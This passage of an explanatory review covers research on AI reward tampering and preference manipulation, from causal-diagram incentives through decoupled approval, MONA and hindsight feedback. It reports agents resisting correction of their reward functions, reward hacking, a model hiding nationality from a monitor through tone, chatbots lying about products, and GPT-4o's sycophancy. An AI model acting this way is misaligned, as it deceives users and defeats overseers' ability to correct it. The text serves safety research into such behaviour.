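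A small diagram is enough to represent the standard learner on the grid. A square stands for the agent's first action, A₁. One circle stands for the arrangement of the rocks and diamonds afterwards, S₂, and another for the reward settings afterwards, w₂. A diamond-shaped node stands for the reward, R₂. Arrows run from A₁ to S₂ and w₂, and from each of those to R₂. The agent can have an incentive to control anything on a path of arrows from its action to its reward. The path through S₂ gives it the intended incentive to control the rocks and diamonds, and the path through w₂ gives it an incentive to tamper with the reward settings.

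Current-reward-function optimisation changes one arrow, so that the reward the agent plans for depends on w₁ instead of w₂, and w₁ was already fixed when the agent chose A₁. The agent can still change w₂, but no arrow leads from w₂ to that reward.

The diagram for starting-preference scoring looks the same, with the person's preferences θ in place of w. At later steps, starting-preference scoring keeps using θ₀, while Everitt and Hutter's design uses w₂ for the second decision, w₃ for the third, and so on. An AI that rated its plans by Bob's current preferences in this way would leave natural Bob alone. If a friend then converted him, the AI would start supplying conspiracy content, whereas an AI under starting-preference scoring still would not. By the same reasoning, a person who orders the tea robot to stop before it steps on the cat changes the standard for the robot's next decision.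 Updating the standard therefore makes an AI respond to corrections, but also to corruption from other sources.

Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that optimises its initial reward function throughout. They point out that it must rely on a memory of that function, and that the agent or something else might alter this memory. Storing a copy outside the simulation avoids this problem.

### Should the agent foresee its own correction?

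Since the agent's reward function can change between decisions, its later actions may undo its earlier ones. Everitt and Hutter call this time inconsistency and describe two ways for the agent to plan. It can predict that its later actions will maximize the later reward function, or it can plan as if it will keep maximizing the current one.

Suppose that a robot can move one rock per step for ten steps, and its present reward function gives it one point for each rock in the goal area at the end. The user has realised that rocks were a mistake and will arrive after step 4 to install a new reward function, under which the robot will collect diamonds. Barring the door would keep the user out but use up one step. In these invented numbers, the robot predicts the following:

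| | Rocks if it leaves the door open | Rocks if it bars the door |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that takes the change into account | 4 | 9 |
| Robot that ignores the change | 10 | 9 |

The robot that foresees the change bars the door because it gains from preventing others from altering its reward function, though it gains nothing from altering the function on its own. In the diagram, a path runs from A₁ through w₂, the next action A₂ and the later state S₃ to R₃, which the agent still rates by w₁. The robot that ignores the change leaves the door open. It wrongly predicts ten rocks, and this mistake makes it accept correction.

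Ignoring the change also causes problems. On the grid, an agent of this type would walk across the setting tiles if they lay on the shortest route, reversing its own goals. It would also have no reason to repair a broken channel through which the user sends corrections. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. It knows that the user will want only a million diamonds, but its present reward function values every diamond, so it starts the process. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the reward function could penalise such actions, but leave open whether designers could specify the penalties reliably in a complicated world.

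An earlier proof by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016) is consistent with this idea. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), it shows that self-modification is harmless when an agent rates futures by its current utility function, but that an agent is dangerous if it rates them by whatever utility function it will have later. An agent that doesn't know how self-modification will affect it may modify itself out of indifference. *The Veto Variable* argues that the first result leaves a gap, because an agent has an incentive to modify the human enforcement process if enforcement stands between it and its goal.

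Everitt and Hutter reasoned about what an optimal agent of each type would do on the grid, and named practical tests as the next step. In a later experiment, in one of the gridworlds in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), an agent trained with a standard method rejected about 95% of the updates to its reward function. An agent whose goal the researchers had rebuilt to make it accept updates accepted about 98%. So ordinary training can produce the behaviour of the robot that bars the door, at least where the agent can reject an update. Everitt and Hutter expected the training method to matter, because algorithms that learn from what the agent will actually do next tend to account for a coming change, while those that learn from the best it could do next tend to ignore it.

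These results assume that the reward settings have no direct effect on the rest of the world. That is reasonable for a number in a computer's memory, but the comparison with people fails because people act on their preferences. A diagram for a simulated user therefore needs an extra arrow from θ₂ to S₃. Because of this arrow, the robot in the previous section gained by soothing its owner, and it would gain even if it ignored its own future changes.

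### Testing the idea in trained agents

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) is the most direct implementation of current-reward-function optimisation so far. Many reinforcement learners store past experiences, each recording a situation, an action, the reward and what came next, and train on samples from that store. The paper's method treats every new experience as a possible change to the agent's values. Before storing one, it makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the experience and the other without it. It then uses the original agent's current estimate of reward to score how each copy would behave, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

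The estimate has to start out good, so Opryshko and colleagues first trained it on experiences that contained no cheating. They tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, with ten training runs each. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raised the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, though the intended goal still favoured diamonds. Ordinary learners exploited the loopholes, but agents with the filter finished about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks.

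One comparison is closer to starting-preference scoring. The researchers removed the filter and froze the reward estimate after the initial training, so a fixed standard judged everything the agent did afterwards. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks and failed where the frozen estimate contained errors. One failure was in a gridworld where the shortest route crosses a forbidden cell and the observed reward includes a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The agent learned to cheat, and its true performance fell sharply. In another task, one run's predicted score rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed. The frozen standard could be exact if the designers wrote the simulated agent's preferences, which would remove this source of failure, but a standard estimated from data would still have it.

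Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the estimate of every policy's total score is within ε of the truth, the filter rejects any experience that would lower the true score by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε. This is because each of the two estimates being compared can be wrong by at most ε, so their difference can be wrong by at most 2ε. But nothing guarantees that ε is small. The method also doesn't protect against a flaw that the estimate already rewards, such as the bonuses in a boat-racing game where an agent learned to circle collecting boosts instead of finishing the race. Without any initial training on clean data, an agent trained with the method cheated as much as the ordinary learner.

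In the tomato-watering gridworld, stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The filter worked only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked the real state of the plants. Judged by the agent's own observations, stepping on the bucket would have looked like a success, just as the painting did to the gardener looking through the window. In most of the other tasks, the filter also used the simulator's true dynamics to predict what the copies would do. An exact simulator and a supply of clean experience are easier to get in a small test than for an assistant working with people.

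### Leaving out effects that run through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) deals with the extra arrow from preferences to the world. It divides the state of the world into a robust part, which the AI may use freely, and a delicate part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Its example of delicate state is a person's political beliefs. Designers may not be able to say which beliefs the AI should encourage, but they can still train it not to use beliefs as a means to something else.

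A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. The training program predicts what the delicate state would have been under a default action and uses that value to calculate the reward, while everything else responds to the AI's real action.

In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If it takes the long route, the ice cream melts and the agent earns only a small reward. A person blocks the short route, and the agent could get past by pushing them into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

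| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1, and the episode ends | 1, and the episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge the person | 0, and the person is now in the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person and then takes the short way, which scores 0 + 10 = 10, while the long way scores 1. The path-specific calculation holds the person's position at "on the path", whatever the agent does. Barging and then taking the short way therefore scores 0 + 0 = 0, because the calculation still treats the person as blocking it. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it. If the person falls into the river by accident, the calculation for the next decision starts with the person off the path. The short way then scores 10, and the agent takes it.

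Designers could get the same result here with an 11-point penalty for barging, but they would have to know the right penalty, and they usually do not know it for changes to someone's preferences.

Under starting-preference scoring, the robot could still gain 3 points by soothing its owner. The path-specific calculation removes that gain if the owner's inclination to press the stop button counts as delicate state. It keeps the chance of a press at 30% after the soothing, so the robot expects 7 points whether or not it soothes the owner. The Overcooked robot would likewise have no reason to manage its partner's tastes by keeping the partner away from the onions. In both cases, the robot plans with a prediction that its designers know is false.

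Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier designs amount to holding some delicate state at its current or default value. In current-reward-function optimisation, that state is the settings of the reward function, and in designs that use a frozen model of a user's preferences, it is the user. Decoupled approval, a way of collecting human ratings, is another example.

### What the calculation needs to know

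To exclude effects that pass through preferences, designers need a diagram of which variables affect which, and a way to observe the delicate ones. They also have to decide which variables count as delicate, which is partly a moral question. In a situation with more than one step, even perfect experiments would not provide the rest of the information they need.

Suppose the AI plants tomatoes and the sight of them gradually changes the gardener's tastes. The state of the plot then affects the reward directly, which should count, and through the gardener's tastes, which should not. The calculation therefore needs the planted plot and the tastes the gardener would have had if the plot had stayed bare. No real garden is both planted and bare. An experimenter who compares planted and unplanted gardens sees each plot only with the tastes that developed alongside it, and needs further assumptions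 to combine the plot from one with the tastes from the other.

In a simulation, the designers can first run the default action and record how the gardener's tastes develop. They then run the AI's action with the same random events, but replace the gardener's tastes with the recorded ones. If this is too difficult, they can use a rule for how tastes normally develop, or keep the tastes as they were at the start. Keeping them fixed is the crudest option, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend it only where the designers can record the starting state and expect little change.

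They compared all three in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks chose the articles and earned 1 point per click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and they grew more interested in the topics they saw. Periodically, the training program replaced the worst-performing networks with copies of the best, which created an incentive to make users' tastes more predictable. In one version, the researchers applied starting-preference scoring to this selection step by computing the selection score with the users' original preferences.

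Over 100 runs with different random starting points, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. Accuracy did not fall much, and users' loyalty, which the researchers had not treated as delicate, changed at about the same rate. Predicting tastes under a default policy worked slightly better than the two simpler methods, and all three added less than 15% to training time.

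But preferences kept drifting in every version. Even a service that recommended articles at random changed its users' preferences, because the simulated users always became more interested in what they saw. Accurate recommendations changed preferences faster because each user saw the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm, and removing the incentive to change a delicate state makes an AI safe only when that state is stable. They could show that these users' preferences were not stable, but they know of no general way to prove that a system is. They also could not calculate how well the service should have scored, because they did not know what a good outcome for the users' preferences would be.

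## What goes wrong when approval is given after the fact?

Aiyen thought that if a simulated agent already wanted to be wireheaded before meeting the AI, an AI that wireheaded it would be working correctly. If the agent approves only afterwards, the AI gets no reward, because the scorer uses the agent's preferences from before the interaction. Scoring after the fact treats both cases the same, so the AI can be rewarded for approval it created itself.

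### One step is enough

When approval is scored after the fact, an AI gets a higher reward for converting Bob to conspiracy theories, even in a single step. It earns 100 points for converting him and 10 for not doing so, because Bob rates the exposure after it has changed his preferences.

Stronger objections from natural Bob don't help, because his rating doesn't count toward the total under after-the-fact scoring. Under real-time scoring, they at least delay the point at which conversion becomes worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues describe the after-the-fact rule as "carte blanche" for influencing people.

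The AI can also gain by choosing the state of mind in which a person looks back. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an ambitious man wants to be a poet until he becomes one, and then he hates it. According to them, the best plan under after-the-fact scoring is to push him towards poetry at every step except the last, then leave him alone. Leaving him alone at the end presumably works because he wants a poet's life again once he has stopped living it, so he approves in retrospect of a period that he disliked at the time.

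### When the later judgement is the better one

People often can't tell how they will feel about something until they have tried it, and their wants and judgements tend to improve with experience. Carroll and colleagues give this as the main attraction of asking for approval after the fact.

Their clickbait example shows the appeal of after-the-fact scoring. Scoring by the user's starting preferences favoured clickbait at every step, because a fresh user rates clickbait at 3 and news at 2. Under after-the-fact scoring, ten items of news score 20, because the user never becomes disillusioned. One piece of clickbait anywhere in the sequence disillusions the user, who then rates clickbait at 0 and news at 1. Those ratings apply to the whole sequence, so the total is at most 9. The AI serves news even if it has only one step, since news scores 2 and clickbait scores 0.

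The same rule, with the same one-step horizon, therefore protects the clickbait user but converts Bob. The clickbait user's mind changed by learning something true about the recommendations, whereas Bob may have learned nothing true. Because θ covers both beliefs and tastes, the scoring rule doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of change.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Diana, whose ratings are identical to Bob's. When she is tired and scrolling on the couch, she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to work out. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. A rule based only on the ratings must treat Diana and Bob the same way, so it can't satisfy someone who trusts Diana's later judgment but Bob's earlier one.

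### Ratings of chatbots

The question matters for deployed systems because developers train them partly on ratings that people give after reading the systems' answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators read two answers from a language model and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

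Carroll and colleagues suggest that RLHF resembles after-the-fact scoring, because evaluators choose between answers after reading them. An answer can therefore be chosen because it flatters the evaluator, sounds authoritative or leaves out anything that would count against it.

The resemblance to RLHF is loose. Carroll and colleagues also list RLHF among the rules that look only one step ahead. They note that fitting a reward model once and then training against it can amount to starting-preference scoring, because the reward model preserves what the evaluators wanted when they gave their ratings. The evaluator is often not the eventual user, so a change in the evaluator's tastes is not the same as a change in the user's.

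Comparing answers may make the problem worse than it is in the formula. In the formula, a converted Bob rates the exposure at 100 and an unconverted Bob rates being left alone at 10, so exposure wins by 90 points. An evaluator who compares two answers reads both before judging them, so if one answer converts him, he judges the other with his new preferences too. Converted Bob rates being left alone at −100, so exposure wins by 200 points.

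The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic, or too ready to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

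OpenAI's account fits the worry about approval given after the fact, since users voted for answers that had just pleased them. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we have only its own estimate of how much the votes contributed to the problem. It also did not report whether the answers changed what users wanted. Researchers can test that more directly with simulated users, whose preferences they can read.

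### Showing evaluators the outcome

A vote on a chatbot's answer comes after the conversation but usually before its consequences. A shopper told that a television has an 8K screen is pleased with the advice, then finds out when the television arrives that the screen isn't 8K. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this gap is a main source of trouble in RLHF, and that evaluators should see the outcome before they rate the answer.

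Their model splits an interaction into a conversation, which ends at step k, and a period of N further steps in which the person acts on the advice. The value of the advice to the person is

U = r(s_k, a_k; θ)γ^k + … + r(s_{k+N}, a_{k+N}; θ)γ^{k+N},

where s is the state of the world, a is what the person does, θ is the person's preferences, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. None of this has happened when the conversation ends. An evaluator who gives a rating at that point has to forecast U, and the forecast rests on beliefs that the AI has just shaped. An AI can raise the forecast by lying about the television, which does nothing for the television.

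In hindsight simulation, a program called a world model predicts what the user will choose and what will happen next, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving a rating. A lie can still lead the simulated user to buy the wrong television, but the evaluator then sees that the user is disappointed and gives the AI a lower rating. Liang and colleagues argue that any mistakes the world model makes do little harm to the AI's incentives as long as nothing the AI writes can affect those mistakes. If the world model is a language model, its operators can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its input.

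Their theorem concerns how much of the future the evaluator needs to see. It assumes that rewards lie within a fixed range of width D and that the evaluator chooses between two outcomes with a standard kind of noise. The probability of preferring the first is σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in value between the two, σ converts any number into a probability, and β sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better one. Showing N steps and leaving out the rest can then shift Δ by at most

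γ^{N+1} D / (1 − γ).

With D = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 9 if the evaluator sees only the conversation, about 3.1 if they also see the next ten steps, and about 0.05 if they see the next fifty. Showing the evaluator enough of the consequences therefore brings their choices arbitrarily close to those of someone who sees everything.

The theorem covers the error from stopping early but not the error from simulating the wrong outcome. It also takes θ as given, so in the model the AI's conversation can't change what the person wants.

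#### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised simulated customers about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task the chatbot had a table listing the cost and eight features of each of three options, such as a television's resolution or a restaurant's wine list. The customer couldn't see the table and had to ask about the options. A larger language model played the customer, chose one option or none, and gave the ratings. For each task the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and they tested on 1,200 further examples.

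They measured true utility separately from ratings. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Any other customer's score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid, so the best possible score was 1. The table shows the shopping results for one assistant, Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to between −1 and 1. PPO trains against a reward model, and DPO trains directly on the comparisons.

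| Training method | Feedback | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbot earned almost perfect ratings while steering customers to products that didn't meet their needs. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K screens when none did. When feedback came after a simulated outcome, the chatbot's rating fell by more than half and the utility became positive, but at 0.18 it was still far below 1. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern. The smaller world model simulated outcomes less accurately but still gave most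 of the benefit, which supports the claim that the world model's errors matter less than its independence.

A study with 200 human participants found a similar result. Each participant was assigned a requirement, questioned one of two chatbots about a set of products and rated the service. They then learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement, rated the service again, and could return the product. Initial ratings on a five-point scale were similar, at 3.74 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After participants learned about their purchase, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71 respectively. Measured regret was 0.64 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0.23 for the one trained with hindsight.

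These effects are large, but they are all on customers' beliefs. Liang and colleagues fixed each requirement before the chatbot said anything, so nothing it said could change what counted as success. In the terms used for simulated agents, the true utility they measure scores the real outcome by the customer's starting preferences. They did not test how well hindsight would work against a chatbot that could talk customers out of wanting 8K.

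### False beliefs and changed tastes

Hindsight and starting-preference scoring fix different faults, and the gardener example shows how they combine. Suppose that tomatoes are worth 10 points to a gardener who wants them, and bare soil is worth 10 to a gardener who has come to like it. Anything else is worth 0. The AI can grow tomatoes, which takes effort and subtracts 2 points from its score. It can also hang a painting of tomatoes behind the window or persuade the gardener to like bare soil, with no deduction for either. The table below gives the AI's score for each action.

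| | The judge looks through the window | The judge sees the real plot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting preferences | Grow 8, paint 10, persuade 0 | Grow 8, paint 0, persuade 0 |
| Preferences at the end | Grow 8, paint 10, persuade 10 | Grow 8, paint 0, persuade 10 |

Seeing the real plot removes only the reward for the painting, and judging by the starting preferences removes only the reward for persuasion. The AI does best by growing tomatoes only when the scorer does both.

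If the designers wrote the gardener's preferences as a formula, the training program can apply it to the state of the simulated world. Many simulated agents have no such formula. One that runs on a neural network may act as though it wants tomatoes even though no line of code mentions them. For such an agent, the designers could save a copy of the whole agent before the AI's first action, let the AI interact with the original, and then show the copy the real outcome and ask it for a score. The copy would have the starting preferences and the benefit of hindsight. Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested this arrangement, so it is an inference from their combined results.

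A saved copy could still be deceived about the outcome. If it judges from a photograph, the AI can fill the plot with plastic tomatoes. If it reads a summary, an AI that supplies any of the text has a reason to slant it. Designers can reduce this danger by generating the description from the simulator's own variables, but they have to decide which ones to include, and a copy told only the number of tomatoes won't object to a poisoned well.

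Another problem is how much of the interaction to show the copy. If it reads the whole conversation in which the AI persuaded the gardener, the same arguments may persuade the copy too. If it reads none of it, it can't object to the persuasion itself, which is what natural Bob objected to when he gave conspiracy talk a low rating. A short, neutral statement that the AI tried to change the agent's tastes, one that leaves out the AI's arguments, might solve the problem.

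### Rating a separately chosen action

A different remedy changes what the supervisor rates. Ideally, the AI describes an action and carries it out only after the supervisor has scored the description, so the action can't affect its own score. But waiting for a score before every move is too slow for training that takes millions of steps.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes a way to get a similar effect without the wait. At each step the AI draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and sends the other to the supervisor. The supervisor scores how good that other action would be, including its long-term consequences, and training uses only that score. The two actions are sometimes the same, but what the AI does at a given step doesn't affect which action the supervisor rates.

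Suppose a supervisor gives 1 point for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. The AI currently works half the time and tampers half the time. If the supervisor rates the action the AI carried out, working brings 1 and tampering brings 10, so training reinforces tampering. With decoupled approval, the AI tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so tampering adds an average of 5 points to the score for either action. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, so the difference is still the supervisor's true preference of 1 point.

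The general argument takes one line. Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true score for query k in state s, and let c be the amount that the executed action adds to it. Let g(k) be the adjustment to the policy that makes k more likely. Training moves the policy by the score times g(k), which on average is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(s, k) g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)].

The last term splits into two factors because the AI draws the query and the executed action independently. The action probabilities must still add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. The average of g(k) is therefore zero, and the effect of the tampering drops out.

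The researchers tried this in a three-dimensional game world where an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's score as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent could push or throw the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored score differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
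|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with a score the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows are for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. Decoupled approval did less well with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and left tampering at 12%. The agent evaded the detector by moving each block a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from approval itself, which already took account of the future and so gave the agent no reason to look for blocks. Decoupling dealt with the blocks the agent met on the way to the apples.

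This method requires a lot from the supervisor. Uesato and colleagues took their approval scores from a network they had trained on the true rewards, and they ran each agent for roughly 100 million steps. A person would often have to judge actions that nobody carried out by imagining where each would have led. They also averaged their results over only two runs per method.

#### What decoupling does for Bob

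The proof assumes that tampering raises the score of every query by the same amount. An AI that puts its user in a generous mood may meet this assumption by raising all ratings equally, and decoupled approval then gives it no reason to do so. Changing the user's tastes violates this assumption, because it raises the ratings of some actions and lowers others. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it increases the score the supervisor gives to that same action, and they say that such actions break the assumption.

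Exposing Bob to conspiracy theories is an action of this kind. Suppose that the AI exposes him with probability p and that he then answers a query drawn independently. Using Bob's ratings as approval, the average scores are

- for the query "expose": 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100
- for the query "do nothing": −100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 110p

Exposure has the higher average once p exceeds 11/31, or about 35%. An AI that starts below that level learns to leave Bob alone, and one that starts above it learns to expose him every time. This is better than rating the executed action, which favours exposure (100 against 10) whatever the AI's starting p. It also fits Uesato and colleagues' suggestion, whose proof they left to later work, that decoupling may still work as long as the AI rarely picks self-aggrandising actions. Asking Bob before the AI does anything would remove the threshold.

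### Approving each step before its consequences

Approval in advance is one half of MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, a training method from Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training reinforces an action for all the reward that follows it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, reinforce each action only for

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted and the overseer supplies the foresight. The AI can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer at the time.

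In Bob's case, the method works only if the AI is short-sighted and the approval comes before the action. If natural Bob judges the first exposure beforehand, it scores −100, against 10 for leaving him alone. The short-sighted AI doesn't count the 100s that would follow, so it leaves him alone at any horizon. If Bob judges the exposure afterwards, it scores 100, and the same AI exposes him at once.

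Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning given the same feedback. In the first setting, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but failed properly designed ones. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

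In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the ordinary model learned to convey it through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant whose expenses nearly equalled their income, it reported a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that the expenses left very little to spare. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions. The experiment is weaker evidence about monitors than it appears, because the ordinary model still conveyed nationality through tone when the researchers once reversed the penalty by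 accident. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. An agent that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score twice. The fully short-sighted agent didn't block the camera, and it still did the task when the overseer's estimates were good. When the estimates were poorer, the agent needed to look a few steps ahead, and at an intermediate horizon it performed well without blocking the camera.

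By design, MONA collects less measured reward than ordinary training, and it can't find good moves that the overseer fails to appreciate. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Se-dol at first looked like a blunder to expert players, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA would have found it. They don't recommend the method for current systems. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as a flattering answer, so it would not by itself have prevented the GPT-4o episode. An AI trained this way still gains from making the overseer think well of its next action.

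#### Do outcomes help or hurt?

Farquhar and colleagues openly disagree with Liang and colleagues about showing outcomes to evaluators. They tried something close to hindsight in the loan task by having an unchanging copy of the decision model finish each case and using the result as the approval for the summary. The model writing the summaries again learned to put nationality into the tone, and the copy responded to the tone without having been trained to.

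Both results can be right because the two groups' outcome measures differ in quality. In the shopping task, the simulated outcome measured whether customers got the feature they had asked for, so an AI that improved the outcome improved what mattered. In the loan task, the outcome rewarded decisions that agreed with nationality, which the designers wanted the model to ignore. Approval given in hindsight rewards earlier steps for whatever improves the outcome measure, even when that measure is faulty.

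Simulated agents with known preferences are closer to the shopping task, because their designers can write an accurate outcome measure. Judging the final outcome by the starting preferences is therefore less risky than it would be with people. But the AI being trained can still exploit, over many steps, whatever the designers leave out. For example, starting-preference scoring rewards the robot that soothes its owner so that nobody presses the stop button, because the robot finishes the task. Under MONA, the soothing would need an overseer's approval as a step in its own right, and the overseer might see what it was for.

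## What have experiments with simulated users found?

Most of the incentives described so far come from worked examples and small gridworlds. Two groups have tested whether ordinary training leads a system to act on these incentives, one with simulated users of a recommender system and the other with simulated chatbot users.

### A recommender that moves its users' tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender's users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulation represents each user's tastes and each item of content as directions on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. At each step the recommender offers a slate, choosing the proportions of different content in it, and the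 user picks one item. Users are more likely to pick items that are close to their tastes and items that make up a large share of the slate.

The simulated users' tastes change as they interact with the recommender. The researchers adapted the rule for this change from an economic model in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy. The simulated users expect future slates of recommendations to look like the most common items in the current slate. A recommender that keeps showing one kind of content therefore leads users to expect more of it, and they come to like it.

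Some preferences also produce more engagement than others. Users near 270° on the circle choose much more consistently than users near 80°. If a slate contains equal amounts of every kind of content, the choice rule gives a user at 270° an average engagement of about 0.86 per item, and a user at 80° about 0.45. All the simulated users began near 130°. Moving them to 270° increases engagement, even though a user at 130° would rate content aimed at 270° at about −0.77.

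Carroll and colleagues used three measures to rate everything a recommender served. E scores engagement by the user's preferences at the time, S by the user's starting preferences, and N by the preferences the user would have developed naturally.

To measure N, the researchers had to decide what "naturally" means. Ideally, it would mean how a person's tastes would change if they could see all content and choose freely. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers used a recommender that offers every kind of content in equal shares at every step. Under this recommender, tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80°, away from the profitable region. Treating this drift as natural is debatable, but anyone can compute it in a simulation.

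The training objective starts from engagement and subtracts a penalty for each gap between E and the other two ratings:

E − ν₁(E − S) − ν₂(E − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁S + ν₂N.

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much each gap matters. The researchers gave E, S and N equal weight, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. Setting ν₁ to 1 and ν₂ to 0 would score by starting preferences alone, but they didn't train a recommender that way.

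#### What the recommenders did

The table shows total scores per interaction, averaged over 1,000 interactions with the simulated users. The last two rows are explained below.

| Recommender | E (current preferences) | S (starting preferences) | N (natural preferences) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
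| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty, trained on a learned user model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Long-horizon, penalised, trained on a learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without a penalty, the recommender trained over a long horizon got the most engagement and pushed users' tastes into one small region of the circle. Its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by users' starting preferences, about the same as items picked without regard to taste. The short-sighted recommender moved users' tastes in the same direction, but less far.

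The penalised long-horizon recommender scored 6.21 by users' starting preferences (S) and 5.28 on current engagement (E). Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, and it leaves engagement lower than with the short-sighted recommender that had no penalty. Since S was higher than E, the recommender was at least some of the time serving tastes that its users had begun to lose. When that happens, E − S is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus.

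The comparison favours the penalised recommender because it was judged on the sum of three scores, which is what it was trained to maximise. The researchers also chose settings in which a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they acknowledge that not every real setting has this property. Their plots of users' preferences, which don't depend on the sum, show that the penalised recommender left those preferences closer to both the starting and the natural ones. But closeness to starting preferences was only one of the three scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from it. The researchers call starting preferences a very crude standard of safety, and they warn that a system that optimised only for these might try to keep people's preferences from changing.

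#### Training without reading anyone's mind

A company that runs a recommender can't observe its users' preferences, so the researchers repeated the experiment without access to them. They generated 10,000 ten-step interactions under a mixture of recommenders and kept only the slates and choices. They trained a neural network to estimate the user's preferences at the next step from the history so far. They assumed they knew the choice rule and used it to turn each estimate into a prediction of what the user would pick from the next slate. Training corrected the network when the actual pick differed. The trained network can then stand in for the user with a new recommender, predicting a choice from each slate for as many steps as the researchers want.

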